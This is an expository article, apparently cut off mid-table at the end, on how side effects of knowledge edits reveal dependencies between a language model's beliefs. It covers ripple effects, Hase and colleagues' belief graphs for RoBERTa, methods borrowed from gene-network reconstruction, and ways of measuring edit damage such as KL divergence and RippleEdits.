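# Inferring how a language model's beliefs depend on one another from the side effects of editing them

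## Beliefs, edits and side effects

Knowledge editing techniques aim to change a trained language model's answer to one factual question without changing its other answers. Some of the others usually change too, and researchers treat these side effects as evidence about the model. If changing answer u also changes answer v, then v may depend on u.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes the citizenship a model reports for Leonardo DiCaprio from the United States to Syria. Suppose an observer asks the model three other questions before and after the edit. The currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship should change from the dollar to the Syrian pound, because that follows from the edit. His birth year, 1974, should stay the same, and so should Marie Curie's birthplace, which has nothing to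 do with him. If the currency and the birth year both change but Curie's birthplace does not, what can the observer infer about how the model arrives at its answers?

The citizenship here is the edited fact, and the other three are probe facts. Any change in a probe fact after an edit is a side effect. It is an entailed change if the probe fact follows from the edited fact, and a collateral change if the two are logically independent. The usual term in the literature is "ripple effect", but authors differ on what it covers. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use it only for the changes a model needs to make for its answers to be consistent with the edit, while others also use it for unwanted changes. Repeating the test over many facts produces a belief graph, with a node for each belief and an edge from u to v wherever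 editing u changes v.

Side effects in real models are less orderly than the example suggests. Qin and colleagues report that direct edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time, while the changes that should follow from them usually occur less than 50% of the time. After the citizenship edit, the models they tested (GPT-2 XL and the larger LLaMA-2) completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and tended to answer "Syria" again when asked what language he speaks. The language answer is a side effect, so it would add an edge to a belief graph, even though it is not an inference.

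### What "belief" means

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the belief graph, uses "belief" in a deliberately minimal sense taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1995). In this sense, a belief is a state that carries information and is separate from any state that motivates, so even a thermostat has beliefs. Dennett argued that we might as well call a raccoon's inner state a belief, because people would go on predicting the raccoon's behaviour by the same reasoning whatever technical term replaced the word.

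Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, set a stricter standard for belief. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists their criteria: the animal has information about the world, uses it flexibly, holds it in separable parts, and can recombine those parts in new ways. Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree, so a state can be more or less belief-like. A piping plover with a nest nearby fakes a broken wing when a predator approaches on foot. The bird can learn which humans are harmless, but it has only this one response to anything it classes as a predator, so its information is tied to a single behaviour. Scrub jays use their information more flexibly. They register which food they have hidden, where and when, and once enough time has passed for the worms to spoil, they go to the peanuts instead.

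Starzak and Newen class Dennett as an instrumentalist, for whom successful prediction is enough to justify talk of beliefs. They are realists, and also require an inner state that produces the behavior. An instrumentalist could be satisfied with a belief graph made by editing if it predicted which answers change together. Most people who build such graphs hope for something closer to what a realist wants, a map of how the model's inner states depend on one another.

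The working test of belief in a language model is consistency. Hase and colleagues found that models of about 100 million parameters gave the same answer to two wordings of a question less than 70% of the time. Larger models are still inconsistent. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks for 13 models and found that many answers flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. An answer that depends on the wording is probably close to changing already, so a small change to the weights may be enough to change it.

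The most direct evidence that the word "belief" is useful here comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder asked nine models for 16 different responses, including probabilities, ratings, bets and decisions, to each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses to a case and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time; weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder take no side on whether these are "really" beliefs. The result also applies only partly to editing, because their cases concern uncertain matters described in the prompt, whereas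 an edit usually targets a fact that the model learned in training.

For the purpose of building graphs, a belief is an answer that a model gives to a factual query with some consistency across wordings. This definition doesn't imply that the model is conscious. "Knowledge" would be a worse word because knowledge, on the traditional view, must be true and justified, and an edited model can give false answers, such as that DiCaprio is Syrian.

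Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the goal of training does not determine how a model achieves it. They note that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. They would call an internal representation a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent across logically related claims, uniform across subjects, and used to produce the model's output. Editing experiments mainly provide evidence about coherence and use.

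Other doubts concern whose beliefs an edit changes. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) raises the possibility that a model trained on text by many authors simulates many agents and has no single set of beliefs, or that it resembles a database, for which consistency doesn't matter. The paper also points out that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to revise its beliefs, so a few training steps on a new fact may not cause anything like revision. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), changing the context easily changes what a model believes, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

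### Triples, and the parts of a transformer

Researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Leonardo DiCaprio, citizenship, United States). An edit replaces the object. To check a triple, researchers turn the subject and relation into a prompt for the model to complete. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) gives the example "The citizenship of Stephen King is", which the model should complete with "American" before an edit and "British" after it. Triples also make it easy to generate the changes an edit entails, because the object of one triple can be the subject of another. If an edit changes DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, and Syria's currency is the Syrian pound, then the model should answer that the currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship is the Syrian pound.

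The format has limits because many relations between facts are probabilistic. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* notes that it is hard to say by how much. DiCaprio's language is another example. Qin and colleagues count "Arabic" as the correct answer after the edit, though getting Syrian citizenship would not make him able to speak Arabic.

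Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at "is" can include what the model has retrieved about "DiCaprio". A feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately. Each part adds its result to the state. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's state.

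Feed-forward layers matter most for editing. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading them as a memory. With x for the incoming hidden state, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the product x · Kᵀ measures how well the state matches each key. The function f typically sets negative matches to zero. Each row of V is a value, and the layer outputs the sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys matched. In a 16-layer model, one key matched text ending in a time range and another matched text about television shows. In the upper layers, the values tended to give more weight to words likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in much the same terms.

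However, key-value pairs do not correspond one-to-one with facts. Human annotators found an average of 3.6 distinct patterns per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. Each answer draws on hundreds of pairs that also contribute to many other answers, so side effects are roughly what one would expect from altering them.

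In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use a coarser version of the same idea. They treat the whole pattern of matches for a subject as one key and the layer's whole output as one value, which carries the subject's properties. Their evidence suggests that the decisive lookups happen in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

The other tool editing research needs is the gradient. The gradient for a given answer has one entry for each weight in the model, showing how much the answer's probability would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training uses gradients to make the right words more likely. Researchers also compare the gradients for two facts. If the gradients point the same way, a small change in the weights that favours one answer will tend to favour the other.

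### Ways of making an edit

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the new fact alone, sometimes with a limit on how much any weight can change. A learned editor is a separate network that takes the gradient for the new answer and outputs a change to the model's weights. Its developers train it to produce changes that hold across paraphrases and leave unrelated answers unchanged.

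Locate-and-edit methods directly change the weights of feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues' ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) adds a rank-one matrix to one layer's weights so that the subject's key retrieves a new value. MEMIT extends this approach to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not alter the layer's output for a large sample of other facts.

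In synthetic document finetuning, a language model generates many documents (news stories, encyclopedia entries, letters) written as if the new belief were true, and the target model trains on them.

The last method states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It scored best of all the methods Cohen and colleagues tried on their benchmark, which tests whether the right facts change after an edit. It is also a useful control, because a side effect that appears when only the prompt has changed cannot come from altered weights.

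### Three explanations of an edge

When an edit to u changes v, the model may have derived v from u. For example, to name the currency of DiCaprio's country, it would retrieve the country and then look up its currency, so changing the country would change the currency. If derivation explains the edges, they should run mainly from premise to conclusion, since a new currency would be at most weak evidence of a new citizenship. The same edge should appear under every editing method, including editing through the prompt, as long as the method changes the country used in the derivation and not just the words that follow one prompt. And v should change to the answer that follows from the new u, not just to any different answer.

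If editing one belief leaves another unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't derive the second from the first. A model trained on many sentences about DiCaprio speaking English can produce "English" without using his citizenship. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* adds that when an edit fails to carry over, the cause may be the editing method, the model's limited capacity for consistency, or training that favours imitating text over holding consistent beliefs.

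Side effects may instead come from shared storage. Qin and colleagues hypothesize that facts which rely on similar weights respond similarly when an edit changes those weights, whatever the logical relation between them. Overlap is symmetric, so if editing u changes v, editing v should tend to change u, although a firmly held answer may stay the same under an edit that would flip a weakly held one. The edge should recur under methods that alter the same weights, weaken under methods that alter other parts of the model, and vanish when the edit is only a sentence in the prompt. It should be only loosely related to meaning. Related facts may well share weights, but so may a statement and its negation, which would explain why the model gives "Syria" as the country of which DiCaprio is not a citizen.

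The edit may also have done general damage. A change that is too large or badly aimed disturbs the whole model and flips whichever answers are easiest to flip. Edges would then run mostly from a few harmful edits to a few fragile beliefs, with no particular connection between the two beliefs that an edge joins. The model's answer about Curie's birthplace would be about as likely to change as its answer about DiCaprio's currency, if it held both equally firmly. In a talk on the early belief graphs, Hase, Diab and colleagues described 5% of updates as highly damaging and conceded that it was hard to understand why individual beliefs were connected.

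If the side effects come from general damage to the model, the edges should change with the editing method, because methods differ greatly in how much they break. *SUIT* (2025) compares methods on 100 edits and tests, among other things, whether the model still lists a person's old siblings after an edit adds a new one. AlphaEdit scored 1.000 on this measure and MEMIT 0.074. Edges that repeat across methods still aren't conclusive evidence of dependence, because a fragile belief could flip under every method.

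More than one of these mechanisms can contribute to the same edge, and even the standard example of a side effect has more than one possible explanation. If the currency answer changes to the Syrian pound, the model may have derived it, or the edit may have written "Syria" so strongly into the state for DiCaprio that everything associated with Syria became more likely. A further edit could help to distinguish these explanations. If Syria's currency is changed to the yen, a model that uses the country to look up the currency should now answer "yen" for DiCaprio too, while an association left over from training would still favour the pound.

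## Building a graph by editing every belief in turn

The most direct way to build a belief graph is to edit every belief in a set, one at a time, and ask the model about all the others after each edit. Hase and colleagues built two graphs this way in 2021. In the 2023 conference version of the same work, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues kept almost all the numbers but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from them.

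### The procedure

The method starts from a set of n beliefs and a saved copy of the model's weights.

1. Ask the model about all n beliefs and record its answers.
2. Pick a belief u and edit the model so that its answer about u changes to a chosen new value.
3. Ask about the other n − 1 beliefs again.
4. Draw an edge from u to every belief v whose answer differs from the recorded one.
5. Restore the original weights and return to step 2 with the next belief, until every belief has had its turn.

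Step 5 matters because side effects accumulate. When Hase and colleagues tested their editing method on one dataset, a single edit left 98.8% of other answers unchanged, but ten edits in a row left only 91.9% unchanged.

The procedure takes n edits and n² queries, with n queries at the start and n − 1 after each edit. About 10,000 beliefs require more than 100 million queries, which is feasible with a small model. Hase and colleagues built their larger graph in 25 hours on one consumer graphics card, averaging under nine seconds for each edit and the 10,443 queries that followed it.

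The graph depends on four choices. One is which beliefs to include. If u affects v only through an omitted belief, the graph will show an edge directly from u to v.

The choice of new value also affects which edges appear. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, a model that infers language from citizenship should change its answer about his language. If the edit makes him British, the same model should still answer "English", so the graph will miss the edge even though the dependence exists. True-or-false questions avoid this problem because they have only one other possible answer.

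A stronger edit is also more likely to flip other answers. An editor can stop as soon as the answer about u changes, or continue until the model is very confident in the new answer, which alters the weights more.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a change. Counting flips is simple, but it treats a belief that falls from 51% to 49% as changed and one that falls from 99% to 55% as unchanged. Hase and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. Geneticists face the same problem when they switch off one gene at a time and measure the activity of all the others. Pinna, Heise and colleagues (2013), in *Reconstruction of large-scale regulatory networks based on perturbation graphs and transitive reduction*, call the result a perturbation graph, and it is the same construction as a belief graph. One of the rules they describe draws an edge from gene i to gene j only if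 the score

z = (activity of j with i switched off − average activity of j) / standard deviation of j

is far enough from zero, with the average and the standard deviation taken over all the experiments. Another rule adds a minimum size for the change, so that a trivial movement in a very steady gene doesn't count. For beliefs, the probability of an answer could take the place of gene activity. An edge would then mean that editing u moved v unusually far by v's own standards, and a belief that wavers under every edit would collect fewer edges.

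### Two graphs of true-or-false beliefs

Both graphs describe copies of RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter transformer. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned one copy for each dataset to label statements true or false. FEVER is a large collection of claims, such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears", for testing fact-checking systems. LeapOfThought pairs each fact, such as "A viper is a vertebrate", with a claim whose truth or falsehood follows from it, such as "A viper has a brain". Hase and colleagues made the fact and the claim separate nodes.

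Some nodes are beliefs only in a loose sense. Hase and colleagues did not check whether the model gave the same answer when these statements were reworded, and some statements are hard to believe or disbelieve. LeapOfThought includes "A friar is the opposite of mineral", and FEVER includes "Los Angeles is known for its food", labeled false.

To edit a belief, they trained all the model's weights on the opposite answer for up to 100 steps. They used standard training algorithms (AdamW for FEVER, stochastic gradient descent for LeapOfThought) because these had done at least as well as learned editors at changing a single true-or-false answer. The table shows the results. The possible edges, densities and averages are calculated from the published counts.

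| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Possible edges | 109 million | 74.7 million |
| Edges found | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Density | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| Average number of edges out of a belief (and into one) | 180 | 1,124 |
| Incoming edges, 95th percentile | 1,088 | 5,347 |
| Outgoing edges, 95th percentile | 390 | 3,087 |
| Right answers that an edit made wrong, 95th percentile | 211 | 2,752 |
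| Update-transitivity | 66.64% | 24.38% |

The row on right answers made wrong appears only in the 2021 version. Every other published count is the same in both.

Every belief in both graphs has at least one edge. Hase and colleagues infer that any belief can be changed by editing some other belief, but this doesn't quite follow, since a belief might have only outgoing edges.

Edges are distributed very unevenly among beliefs, especially incoming edges. On FEVER, the most fragile 5% of beliefs each have more than 1,088 incoming edges, six times the average, so together they receive at least 30% of all the edges in the graph. The most influential 5% each have more than 390 outgoing edges, about twice the average. The 2023 version describes these as "core" beliefs, which a model cannot change without changing much else. In their earlier talk, Hase and colleagues attributed the pattern to damaging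 edits instead. These are different explanations of similar numbers, and the counts alone are not enough to show which is right.

LeapOfThought's density of 13% may depend a lot on which answers the model was edited to give. In a separate test of the same editor on the same dataset, Hase and colleagues only corrected the model's mistakes, and each edit changed about 4.5% of the other answers. All the facts in LeapOfThought are true, so correcting a mistake always meant moving the model from "false" to "true". For the graph, they reversed each answer, and since the model called most of these statements true, most edits pushed it towards "false". A model with only two possible answers can make such an edit partly by becoming more likely to answer "false" in general, which would flip many weakly held answers at once. This is only a guess, because Hase and colleagues did not separate the edges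 by the direction of the edit, but doing so would be an easy way to check.

Hase and colleagues found that wrong answers changed more often than right ones when the model's other beliefs were edited. On FEVER, wrong answers changed about 4% of the time and right answers 2.5% of the time. Both rates are higher than the graph's overall density of 1.7%, so they must come from a different set of edits. Wrong answers probably do change more often, though, because the difference was much larger on zsRE, a set of open-ended questions, where about 25% of wrong answers changed and only about 4% of right ones. Many of the wrong answers changed to other wrong answers.

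Hase and colleagues looked for reasons behind individual edges and found none. In one part of the FEVER graph, reversing the model's answer on whether the song "Hot Right Now" is from the album *Nextlevelism* changed its answer about the date of the blues singer Bessie Smith's death. Reversing the answer about Bessie Smith changed the answer about who wrote the film *Despicable Me 2*. They concluded that whether one belief changes another "appears essentially random", and the 2023 version presents this as a negative result about how models organize their beliefs.

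That conclusion rests on one hand-picked group of nine claims and three random groups of 20. At a density of 1.7%, a random group of 20 claims would have only six or seven of its 380 possible edges, and few pairs of its claims would be on related subjects. Nobody would notice in samples this small if related beliefs were several times more likely to affect each other. Another of their results suggests that subject matter does have an effect. On a dataset of questions about people, an answer about the same person as the edited fact was about 16 percentage points more likely to change than a random answer. So the graphs show that a great many edges join unrelated beliefs, but they don't rule out that meaning influences where the edges fall.

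### What editing one belief at a time can identify

Even if each edit changed one belief and affected others only through that belief, the graph would not show which beliefs depend directly on which. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of a direct cause, applied to genes: a is a direct cause of b if changing a changes b while everything else is held fixed. Editing one belief does not hold the others fixed, so it reveals the total effect, including any effect that passes through other beliefs.

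Wagner (2001), in *How to reconstruct a large genetic network from n gene perturbations*, worked out how much of the direct structure total effects can reveal. For each gene i, let Acc(i) be the set of genes that change when an experimenter perturbs i, and let Adj(i) be the set that i influences directly. Wagner proved that if the network has no cycles, exactly one network has the fewest edges of all those consistent with the data, and that

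Adj(i) = Acc(i) minus every gene that belongs to Acc(j) for some j in Acc(i)

gives its edges. In words, if i affects j and j affects k, then j is enough to explain the effect of i on k, and the rule removes the edge from i to k.

A model might have three beliefs about DiCaprio: his citizenship, the currency of his country, and the central bank that issues the currency. If editing the citizenship changes both of the others, editing the currency changes only the bank, and editing the bank changes neither, Wagner's rule produces a chain from citizenship to currency to bank. It leaves out a direct link from citizenship to bank because the path through currency already accounts for that effect. But the three edits would have the same results if the model also looked up the bank directly from the country. The edits therefore establish which beliefs are upstream of which, but the real network may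 have more edges than the simplest graph consistent with that order. Wagner argued that evolution tends to remove unnecessary links between genes, which makes the simplest network more plausible. It is unclear whether training does the same for a language model.

Cycles create another ambiguity. If five genes influence one another in a ring, perturbing any one of them changes the other four, whatever their order. Wagner's method therefore merges such a group into a single node. Beliefs that imply each other, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris", would form such a group in any consistent model.

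Effects can also cancel. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012) explains that in a linear system, the total effect of a variable u on a variable v is found by multiplying the effects along each directed path from u to v, then adding up the results. If one path raises v and another lowers it by the same amount, editing u leaves v unchanged, and the graph doesn't show that v is downstream of u.

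Measuring the size of each effect, and not just whether an answer flipped, makes it possible to go further. Let G be the matrix of direct effects and R the matrix of total effects. Paths of two steps contribute G², paths of three steps contribute G³, and so on, so in a linear system without cycles

R = I + G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹, and therefore G = I − R⁻¹.

The direct effects can be recovered from the full set of total effects by inverting a matrix, but real measurements are noisy and inversion can magnify the noise. Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data*, therefore look for an approximate inverse with few non-zero entries. Their method can also handle cycles by rescaling the formula. Among 788 human genes, they found significant total effects for 131,155 pairs, about 21% of those possible, and explained them with a network of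 10,423 direct edges, or 1.7% of possible pairs. For 4,183 pairs, the effect predicted from the shortest path alone was larger than the total effect, so other paths were partly cancelling it.

This comparison is useful for LeapOfThought, where the graph has 13% of all possible edges, because a fairly sparse set of direct dependencies could produce that many total effects. That may not be what happened here, since these methods all require that perturbing i affects j only through i. Switching off a gene comes reasonably close to meeting this condition, but training all of a model's weights on one answer may not, if u and v share storage. In that case v changes without depending on u, and algebra on the total effects cannot remove the edge.

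### Update-transitivity

The assumptions behind Wagner's method imply that if A affects B and B affects C, editing A should also change C unless effects cancel, because there is a path from A to C. A belief graph can test this. Hase and colleagues measured the share of such chains in which editing A does change C, which they call update-transitivity. It was 66.64% on FEVER and 24.38% on LeapOfThought. For LeapOfThought they used a sample of 4,000 beliefs, because even that took 45 hours to compute.

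Wagner points out that no network could produce some lists of effects. One example is a list in which perturbing gene 3 changes gene 2, and perturbing gene 2 changes gene 1, but perturbing gene 3 leaves gene 1 unchanged. About a third of the chains on FEVER are inconsistent in this way, as are about three quarters of those on LeapOfThought. Wagner tested how the method handles missing data by deleting up to about 5% of the effects from simulated networks, and the reconstructions lost edges roughly in proportion. The effects used to build the belief graphs are probably much further from a consistent list than that. A review, *Inferring cellular networks*, also notes that the method does not account for measurement noise.

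Removing implied edges from these graphs would therefore be hard to justify. The rule deletes the edge from A to C because B is supposed to explain it, but on LeapOfThought a chain through B changes C only about a quarter of the time. Pinna and colleagues developed more cautious rules for noisy data. In one, a path can replace an edge only if every step is more certain than the edge. They also found that considering only two-step paths was often enough, and sometimes better, in large simulated gene networks. Rules like these would delete fewer edges by mistake, but they would not make the remaining edges direct dependencies.

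But a low score doesn't prove that the model is inconsistent. Hase and colleagues note that a further belief D may govern the relation between B and C. Suppose a model believes that the Smith family lives in France (A), and so that Ann Smith lives in France (B) and Bob Smith lives in France (D). It also believes that Ann and Bob live in the same country (C). Moving only Ann to Spain should change C. Moving the whole family to Spain changes both B and D, so C should stay the same. A therefore affects B and B affects C, but A doesn't affect C, even though the model has reasoned correctly. In Wagner's terms, the effects through B and D cancel.

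Counting flips can also break chains, so that editing A flips B and editing B flips C, but editing A doesn't flip C. This can happen if C depends on how confident the model is about B. Editing B may make the model almost certain of the new answer, while editing A may only just flip B, which isn't enough to flip C.

A high score isn't good evidence of consistency either. Reversing the answer about "Hot Right Now" also changed the answer about *Despicable Me 2*, so the chain linking them through Bessie Smith's death counts as complete, though a sensible model would have none of its three edges. Hase and colleagues expect a logically consistent model to score 100% where no belief like D interferes. But a model with a few fragile beliefs that flip under almost any edit would also complete many chains, so the percentages mean little without an estimate of how many chains would be complete by chance.

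### Larger models

No one appears to have published a full graph of this kind for a larger model. The two existing graphs describe models that are tiny by current standards and could answer only "true" or "false". Hase and colleagues expected belief graphs to become more useful as models grew more consistent and truthful, but nobody has tested that prediction directly.

Computation is probably not the main obstacle. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 64 times as much as RoBERTa-base. Editing the FEVER claims would take the equivalent of about 1,600 hours on the GPU that Hase and colleagues used. Many machines could share the work, since each edit starts from the original weights.

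Later research has mostly measured a small part of the graph. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) checks only the facts that an edit is most likely to disturb, which it selects by how close their internal representations are to the edited fact's. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) looks at a neighbourhood of facts around each edit, including both facts that should change and facts that should not. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) uses the model's weights, rather than queries, to calculate how much an edit to one fact should interfere with another.

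These shortcuts are useful for repairing side effects, because they focus on where side effects are most likely. They are less useful for finding out how beliefs depend on one another. For example, a search limited to the neighbourhood of "Hot Right Now" would cover the song's artist and album, but probably not the date of Bessie Smith's death.

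## Measuring what an edit changed

Whether a belief graph has an edge from u to v depends on how researchers measure the change in v. The simplest measure is whether the model's top answer changed. Researchers also measure how far the probabilities moved, whether the new answer follows from the edit, or how the model's behaviour changed on prompts with no obvious connection to the edit.

### Counting changed answers

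Hase and colleagues use the retain rate, the share of answers that stay the same after an edit:

retain rate = (probe facts with the same answer before and after) / (all probe facts)

The FEVER graph has 1.7% of its possible edges, which means that the average edit had a retain rate of 98.3%.

A high retain rate on random probes can hide damage close to the edited fact. Hase and colleagues therefore built Local Neutral data, pairs of questions about the same person that involve logically independent relations. If an edit changes the award that Mary Good received, for example, the model's answer about where she studied should stay the same. The researchers took the facts from Wikidata5m, a database of more than 20 million triples.

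The table shows retain rates after a single edit to BART-base, a small transformer that generates its answers as text. SGD is ordinary training on the new answer. KnowledgeEditor and SLAG are learned editors, and Hase and colleagues developed SLAG.

| Editing method | All data | Local Neutral data | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 58.62% | 41.46% | 17.16 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 53.58% | 40.84% | 12.74 |
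| SLAG | 63.51% | 47.85% | 15.66 |

Logical dependence can't explain much of the gap, because a person's awards are weak evidence of where they studied. The gap also appears with all three methods, so it isn't specific to one editor. The most likely cause is that both questions about Mary Good contain her name, so the model probably processes them through similar hidden states. The editor's training matters too. When Hase and colleagues added a penalty for disturbing Local Neutral answers, the retain rate on those answers rose by 9.71 points.

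Even on random probes, one SLAG edit changed more than a third of the answers. Many of these answers were already unstable before the edit, since the model gave matching answers to two wordings of a question only 25.8% of the time. After ten edits in a row, a version of SLAG trained for sequential edits left 27.76% of answers unchanged on all data and 7.36% on Local Neutral data.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed nearly all of these side effects. The single SLAG edit changed 36% of the other answers but lowered accuracy on them by only 1.71 points, probably because most changes were from one wrong answer to another.

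### Measuring shifts in probability

A finer measure than a flip is the change in the log-probability of the model's original answer, a:

Δ = log p_after(a) − log p_before(a)

A negative value means that the edit made the original answer less likely, whether or not another answer overtook it. However, Δ leaves out what happened to the other answers. To include them, researchers can compare the logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of answer i, the distance between the two sets of logits is

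d = √ Σᵢ (zᵢ,after − zᵢ,before)²

Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, so it makes sense to subtract the average from each set first. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities directly:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ,before · log(pᵢ,before / pᵢ,after)

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The following table applies all four measures to three invented cases, using natural logarithms. The original answer comes first in each list of probabilities.

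| Case | Before | After | Flip? | Δ | d | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answer | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.48 | No | −0.63 | 2.70 | 0.56 |
| Near tie | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | Yes | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Reordered alternatives | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | No | 0 | 3.11 | 0.88 |

The first change is much larger than the second on every graded measure, but only the second counts as a flip. In the last case, the original answer is exactly as likely as before, so only d and KL show that the edit replaced one strong alternative with another.

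Logit distance can overstate the effect of an edit by counting changes to answers the model will almost never give. For example, if an answer's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit can rise by about 7. KL divergence largely ignores such changes because it weights each answer by its probability before the edit.

The choice of measure can affect which editing method looks safest. CounterFact is a benchmark of false edits, such as moving the Louvre to Rome. Its specificity score is the share of prompts about other subjects (other things in Paris, say) for which the true answer is still more probable than the edit's new answer. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Llama 3 scored 65.57% after editing with AlphaEdit and 47.41% after editing with MEMIT. But the average KL divergence was 0.62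 for AlphaEdit and 0.43 for MEMIT, so AlphaEdit disturbed the model more by this measure. The specificity scores come from 2,000 edits and the divergences from a sample of 200, so part of the reversal may be due to MEMIT performing poorly over long runs of edits.

The same paper measures how many of the model's most likely next tokens stay the same after editing. On zsRE, AlphaEdit preserved the top token for only 32.4% of probes, but it preserved 64.1% of the top ten tokens. So some of the flips were probably changes in the order of answers that were already likely. Graded measures like these are also more precise targets than flips for GradSim and CLaRE, which predict side effects from gradients and activations.

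### Testing whether the right answers change

None of these measures distinguishes changes that should happen from changes that shouldn't. Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark makes this distinction by giving each edit a list of probe facts with known correct answers. They describe it as containing 5,000 edits, although its three subsets (2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects) add up to 4,000. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 probes, divided among six criteria. The examples below all follow from an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

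| Criterion | Correct result after the edit | Kind of change tested |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | Entailed |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Entailed |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Entailed |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) | Entailed |
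| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Collateral |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | Collateral |

Compositionality I tests combine the edited fact with another fact about its new object, and compositionality II tests combine it with a fact whose object is the edit's subject. Subject aliasing is the easiest test of an entailed change because it does little more than reword the edited fact.

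Deciding which changes an edit entails can be difficult. Cohen and colleagues give the example that adding Carminowe as Prince's sibling shouldn't change who Prince's mother is. But they also give a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's. Anyone who classifies the edges of a belief graph as entailed or collateral has to decide many such cases.

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit facts about popular subjects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. ROME scored 100% on subject aliasing and preservation, but only 22.0% on logical generalization and 20.6% on relation specificity, which tests facts about the subject that are unrelated to the edit. They included only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the relation specificity score means that the model afterward answered nearly four-fifths of the questions about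 unrelated facts wrongly.

When the new fact was stated in the prompt instead, the model scored 57.2% on logical generalization and 78.0% on relation specificity. The second score means it got 22% of the independent facts wrong even though its weights hadn't changed, so altered weights can't be the only cause of collateral changes.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers for each of several combinations of model and editing method. LLaMA edited with ROME repeated its old answer in 20.5% of these cases. In 45% it avoided answering, with words like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the other 34.5% it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. A graph based on flips would have an edge in most of these cases, just as it would if the model had reached the right conclusion.

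*Revisiting Ripple Effects* separates the facts that should change after an edit from those that should stay the same. The positive ripple rate is the share of the first group for which the edited model gives the correct new answer. The negative ripple rate is the share of the second group that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. Across five methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged 62.53% and the negative rate averaged 64.74%. The negative rate probably understates the damage, because its denominator includes facts that the model already got wrong before the edit and so could not lose.

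The 2023 scores are now mostly of historical interest. The table gives some results from 2026, including those from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026). All use the popular subset of RippleEdits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* proposes Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which plans the changes to related facts together and skips edits that fail a check.

| Source | Model and method | Edits scored | Logical generalization | Relation specificity |
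|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Jo | Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | Successful edits (44 of 100) | 19% | 65% |
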